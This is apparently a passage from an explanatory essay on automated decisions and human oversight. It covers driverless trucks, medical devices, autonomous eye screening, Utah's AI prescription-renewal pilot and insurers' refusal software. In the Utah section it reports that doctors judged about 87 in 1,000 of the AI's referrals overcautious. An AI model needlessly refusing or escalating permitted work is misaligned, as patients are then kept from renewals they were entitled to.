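The scores probably affected far more people than the deactivations did. A rider with a low score might find the best shifts already taken, but would have no formal refusal to appeal. Under the new directive, a human would have to decide on deactivations, but software could still rank riders if the company explained the ranking and reviewed decisions on request.

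### Trucks without drivers

A driverless truck makes decisions too quickly for a person to approve each one. At 65 miles an hour, it travels about 29 metres a second. If a remote worker needed ten seconds to look at the camera images and respond, the truck would travel about 290 metres in that time. Braking and steering therefore have to be automatic, and people do most of the oversight beforehand, by testing the system and deciding on which roads and in what weather it may drive.

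The American company Aurora Innovation began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston without a driver in spring 2025. Its remote staff can give a truck guidance, such as how to get past a closed lane, but they do not steer it. Their role falls between approving each action ("in the loop") and being entirely absent ("out of the loop").

Aurora's count of "driverless" miles includes those driven with an observer in the driver's seat. Paccar, the truck's manufacturer, asked for a person there within weeks of the launch, and Aurora said that the observer it provided did not drive. By October 2025 the total had passed 100,000. Those miles are evidence that software can drive a truck on a motorway, but a person was aboard for most of them. Another American company, Kodiak, was by then using trucks with nobody in the cab to carry sand to oil wells in West Texas, on private roads with much less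 traffic.

Both companies sell driverless technology and choose what to announce. To judge how much their trucks operate without oversight, a regulator would need to know how many miles they drove on public roads with nobody aboard, and how often remote staff had to help per thousand of those miles.

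## Automated decisions in health care

In 1980 surgeons in Baltimore implanted the first automatic defibrillator in a patient. It monitored the heart and gave a shock when it detected a dangerous rhythm, whether or not a doctor was nearby. Medical devices were making life-or-death decisions without supervision decades before hospitals began to use machine-learning systems.

### Devices that act alone

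The pads of an automated external defibrillator record the heart's electrical activity for several seconds, and a program measures features such as the rate, size and regularity of the waves. The program calls for a shock if the heart muscle is quivering instead of pumping (ventricular fibrillation), and for some very fast rhythms. It does not call for one when the trace is flat, because a shock cannot restart a heart with no electrical activity.

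In 1997, an American Heart Association task force recommended that these programs detect more than 90% of clear cases of ventricular fibrillation and withhold a shock from more than 99% of people with a normal rhythm.

Automated insulin systems for people with diabetes make small, frequent decisions without a person approving each one. A sensor under the skin estimates the user's glucose level every five minutes, and a program adjusts the flow of insulin from a pump. One program, Control-IQ, predicts the level 30 minutes ahead. In its standard mode, it keeps the user's usual rate if the prediction is between 112.5 and 160 milligrams per decilitre. It increases the flow above that range, reduces it below that range, and stops it if the prediction is under 70. Users still have to tell the system about meals.

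Insulin pumps that adjust the dose automatically every five minutes make 28,800 dosing decisions a day for 100 users, while a defibrillator on an office wall may go years before making one. The number of decisions is a poor guide to the risk. Someone whose usual rate is one unit of insulin an hour receives about 0.08 units in five minutes, so a single wrong adjustment hardly matters and the next can correct it. A sensor that reads far too high all night is much more dangerous, because it causes dozens of wrong adjustments in the same direction.

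### The American Medical Association's classes

The American Medical Association maintains the codes that American doctors use for billing. Since 2022, its code book has sorted medical software into three classes by the work it does for the doctor.

| Class | What the software does | What the doctor does |
|---|---|---|
| Assistive | Detects something relevant, such as a suspicious spot on a scan | Interprets it and writes the report |
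| Augmentative | Analyses or measures data to produce a clinically useful result | Interprets the result and writes the report |
| Autonomous | Interprets the data and reaches a conclusion by itself | Depends on the level |

The autonomous class has three levels. At level I, the software offers a diagnosis or a treatment option, and a doctor must act to put it into effect. At level II, the software starts the action but alerts a doctor, who can override it. At level III, the software starts the action, and a doctor who disagrees must take the initiative to contest it.

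"Autonomous" therefore covers both software that only reaches a conclusion and software that acts on one. By these descriptions, an insulin system that changes a dose is at level III, even if engineers wrote its formulas by hand. A machine-learning system that finds tumours better than most radiologists is only assistive if a radiologist still has to interpret each scan.

### Diagnosis without a doctor reading the image

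The best-known use of autonomous AI diagnosis is for diabetic retinopathy, in which diabetes damages the small blood vessels at the back of the eye. Early detection and treatment can usually prevent blindness, but many people with diabetes miss their regular eye examinations.

IDx-DR, since renamed LumineticsCore, lets a primary-care clinic do the test itself. A staff member with a few hours' training photographs each eye twice, and no clinician has to read the photographs. The software checks that they are clear enough, looks for signs of damage such as tiny bleeds, and uses what it finds to give one of two results: refer the patient to an eye specialist, or repeat the test in 12 months.

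Abràmoff and colleagues reported the trial behind the product in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2018. They recruited 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten primary-care sites. Specialists at a reading centre, who did not see the software's results, judged the same eyes from wider photographs and additional scans. Of the 819 people with complete results, 198 had more than mild disease, and the software detected 173 of them. It correctly cleared 556 of the other 621.

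After adjusting for how they had recruited patients, the researchers reported a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%, above the preset targets of 85% and 82.5%. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the system in April 2018.

In ordinary use, a specialist would examine only the patients the software flags. In the trial, the software flagged 238 people, 65 of them wrongly, and a specialist would correct those errors. It cleared 581 people, 25 of them wrongly, and a clinic would have told those 25 to come back in a year. In effect, the software alone decides the cases it clears, which were 71% of the total.

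Two similar products, EyeArt and AEYE-DS, had received FDA clearance by the end of 2022. In Europe, ChestLink obtained approval in 2022 to report chest X-rays by itself, but only when it finds nothing abnormal. A radiologist reads the rest. DERM, which assesses photographs of skin lesions for cancer, received European approval for autonomous use in 2025 and can clear lesions as harmless without a dermatologist. The total number of autonomous devices is harder to establish because the FDA's public list of more than 1,000 AI-enabled devices does not show which ones work without a clinician's review.

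Unsupervised AI diagnosis had been tested and authorised, but it did not quickly become widespread. Wu and colleagues, writing in *NEJM AI* in 2023, searched a large database of American insurance claims for 16 procedures that use medical AI. Only two, the diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy and an assessment of coronary artery disease, had more than 10,000 claims each between 2018 and mid-2023. Roughly 38 million Americans have diabetes, so even tens of thousands of retinopathy tests would have reached very few of them. Claims data omit tests that clinics do not bill for, and use may have grown since.

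### Prescription renewals in Utah

Language-model agents are at an earlier stage than these devices. In *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship*, Ranisch and Salloch (2026) found only a few examples of more or less autonomous agent networks that had been tested in health care. They also thought that agents working fully independently of professionals would be inappropriate in many medical settings.

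In January 2026, Utah began a test that lets the company Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions. State law reserves prescribing for licensed professionals, so the state agreed not to enforce some of its rules for 12 months. The signed agreement, *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026), lists 192 drugs, including contraceptives, blood thinners and treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes, asthma and depression. The AI may renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start a new treatment, change a dose or renew controlled substances.

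A renewal goes through several steps:

1. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label.
2. The software checks a national prescription database for a more recent prescription. If the dose or schedule has changed, the case goes to a doctor.
3. The AI asks why the patient takes the drug, whether it works, and about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and any blood tests that are due.
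4. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, the AI approves the renewal, and the software sends it to a pharmacy. Otherwise a doctor takes over.

The patient can ask for a doctor at any point. The pharmacist can see that an AI produced the renewal and can refer it to one of Doctronic's doctors.

The agreement reduces human review in three phases. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, a doctor reviews every decision afterwards. From then on, doctors check 5–10% of renewals each month.

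Other accounts describe more review at the start. Medical Economics (2026) reported that doctors must check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. The drug list has nine classes, so this could mean 2,250 advance reviews instead of 250. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the trial was still in its first phase after seven months, which the higher number would help to explain. Matt Pavelle, a co-founder of the company, said in the article that doctors were still in the loop "but the AI is still doing all the work". Up to that point, a doctor had to authorise every renewal, even though the trial was famous for letting AI prescribe alone.

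### What Doctronic's doctors found

The state published results for the first five months. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a doctor. Reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the rest. A second doctor then looked at those disputed cases. Fierce Healthcare reports that at least one of the two doctors found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. For every 1,000 requests, these percentages imply that:

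- the AI recommended 720 renewals, and the first doctor accepted about 655 of them
- the second doctor accepted about 43 of the remaining 65, leaving about 22 that neither doctor supported
- the AI referred 280 requests to a doctor, who considered about 87 of the referrals overcautious

The 97% agreement rate is biased in the AI's favor. The second doctor examined only renewals that the first had questioned, so the second opinion could raise the rate but never lower it. A fairer test would also have given second doctors some renewals that the first had accepted, since they might have questioned a few. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic and judged the cases from information that the AI had collected.

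If neither doctor would support about 3% of renewals, 1,000 renewals a month would include about 30 such renewals. In the third phase, doctors would review a 10% sample, which would be expected to contain three of the 30, and they would see those only after the prescriptions had gone to the pharmacy. Sampling can reveal that a system is getting worse, but it cannot protect most of the patients affected.

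More recent figures are less favorable. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), written by a physician, cites data that the Utah public broadcaster KUER published in October. From January to September, patients made 2,317 requests, and the AI completed fewer than 600, about a quarter. This does not necessarily contradict the 72%, because some patients may have dropped out before the AI could make a recommendation or asked for a drug that wasn't on the list. Doctors flagged 13 of the renewals they reviewed for safety concerns on which both reviewers disagreed with the AI. Doctronic says it has had no adverse events. The state has recruited ten volunteer clinicians to check the company's results.

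Adam Oskowitz, the other co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more requests where it has been overcautious. Such a change would be a decision about the system's rules, like moving a lender's cut-off. The state office has said it is not in a hurry to reduce referrals.

### The dispute over renewals

Doctors object that renewals are also a chance to notice changes in a patient's health. In March, 11 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to halt the trial, according to *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026). The board's head, Alan Smith, pointed out that a blood thinner can become dangerous if the patient has developed a stomach ulcer. The American College of Physicians opposes any renewal that a doctor does not review at the time.

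Researchers wrote in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, as quoted by Nonalgorithmic, that "rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." Some drugs on the list, such as levothyroxine for thyroid disease, are safe only with regular blood tests. The AI can ask whether a patient has had the test, but public documents do not show that it can see the result or a doctor's notes. A patient who misremembers could therefore pass every check.

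The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied to the board that a doctor was still reviewing every refill and that the agreement was a controlled test. Doctronic argues in its proposal that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers whether to require access to patients' health records, and weighs the advantages of access against the information clinicians ordinarily have when they renew a prescription. Comparing the AI with ordinary practice is the right way to judge safety, since an imperfect AI could still ask more questions than a busy doctor does. But nobody has yet published a trial that compares the two, and the office's status report, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, acknowledged after about three months that it had no robust evidence of benefit.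 The office had also received no reports of serious safety incidents by then.

It is also unclear who would be held responsible for a mistake. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that the health-policy scholar Michelle Mello considers the early reviews and automatic referrals meaningful safeguards. But she called the contract murky about Doctronic's accountability for injuries, according to TechTarget. The agreement preserves patients' right to sue. It also shields a doctor from professional discipline if the doctor relies on the AI and takes part "solely by being the named prescriber", without dealing with the patient. With the state's consent, a prescription could therefore carry the name of a doctor who had made no judgement about it.

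Utah has since approved other trials. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) lists pilots by Legion, Nolla and August AI alongside Doctronic's. In October the state allowed an AI system to issue first-time acne prescriptions, but doctors must review every case, according to KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026).

### Insurers' refusals

Doctronic and the makers of eye-screening software advertise what their systems do alone, but health insurers usually say that their doctors make the decisions. In 2023 the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum checked this against internal records from Cigna, a large American insurer. Cigna's software, called PxDx, compared the treatment on each claim with a list of diagnoses for which the company would pay. Claims that did not match went to a company doctor, who could sign refusals in batches. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's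 doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 refusals take 100 hours of doctors' time, compared with 25,000 hours at five minutes each. Cigna replied that the reporting was misleading, that PxDx was a simple code-matching tool and not AI, and that it helped the company pay doctors faster. It added that the reviews took place after treatment and so did not deny anyone care, though a refusal could still leave a patient with a bill.

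Cigna's point about AI is fair. PxDx seems to have followed rules that people wrote, so it should be counted as an automated decision system but not as a machine-learning system. However, this does little to defend the doctors' role, because if matching two codes was enough to settle a claim, the doctor's signature added no medical judgement.

The dispute over UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, is about nH Predict, a program that compares a patient with past patients to estimate how long they will need nursing-home care after leaving hospital. In 2023 the health news site STAT reported that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 3% of the program's estimates, and later within 1%. For an estimated stay of 20 days, 1% is about five hours. Even if the limit applied to an average over many patients, it left staff very little room to disagree with the program. UnitedHealth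 replied that the tool only helps to plan care, and that the company bases coverage decisions on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan.

Families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. They alleged that the program had an error rate of 90%, because about nine in ten appeals against refusals succeeded. They also alleged that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. These figures do not establish an error rate, because they would leave 99,800 of every 100,000 refusals unexamined. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the true rate could be far below 90%. It could also be high, since many patients may be too ill to appeal.

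In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims but let the families pursue those for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. UnitedHealth's policy documents said that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions, so a central question was whether they had. The ruling did not establish that the software had made any of the coverage decisions.

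In 2025 the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, whose members are the states' insurance regulators, reported that 84% of the 93 health insurers it surveyed used AI or machine learning in some way. Like the figures for banks, this one does not measure how many refusals software decided.

### Laws that require a clinician to refuse

Several states now require that a person make any decision to refuse care as medically unnecessary. California's law, in force since January 2025, allows only a physician or another qualified professional to refuse or reduce care on that ground. Texas followed in September 2025 with a law that forbids companies reviewing requests for care to use automated systems to refuse them, wholly or partly. An Arizona law that took effect in July 2026 requires an insurer's medical director to personally review each refusal based on medical necessity and exercise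 independent judgement.

Arizona's wording addresses the problem in the Cigna case most directly because it requires doctors to exercise independent judgement. If regulators enforced that duty, it would stop a doctor from signing 50 refusals at once, which a rule that a doctor must make the refusal would not do by itself. The Texas law does not require anyone to assess the doctor's judgement, but an insurer could argue that software which only selects claims for review plays no part in refusing them.

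Medicare's WISeR trial also automates approvals and requires a clinician for every refusal. This protects patients from the outcome they are most likely to contest, while the cost of a wrong approval falls mainly on the insurer. In autonomous eye screening, by contrast, a specialist sees the patients the software flags, and the software alone dismisses those it classifies as healthy, including any whose disease it has missed. Patients wrongly told that their eyes are fine have no reason to appeal, unlike those wrongly refused an injection, who know about the refusal and can challenge it.

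### Open automation and nominal review

Eye-screening software makes one narrow diagnosis without a clinician. Because its maker said so openly, regulators could demand a trial of the software by itself, and anyone can look up how often it misses disease. The maker has also said that it accepts liability for the software's performance. An insurer that describes its software as a guide for doctors has no comparable error rate to publish, and few people test whether the doctors actually make the decisions.

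An openly automated system produces evidence of its mistakes, whereas a doctor's signature on a system's prediction can hide them. This does not necessarily make the openly automated system safer. An automated eye test can miss one diseased patient in eight and still meet its target, and a conscientious insurance doctor may protect many patients from bad predictions.

Doctronic's trial agreement requires monthly reports on how many renewals the AI accepted and refused, how many of each a doctor reviewed, and how often the doctor agreed with the AI. State regulators could ask insurers for the same figures on refusals.
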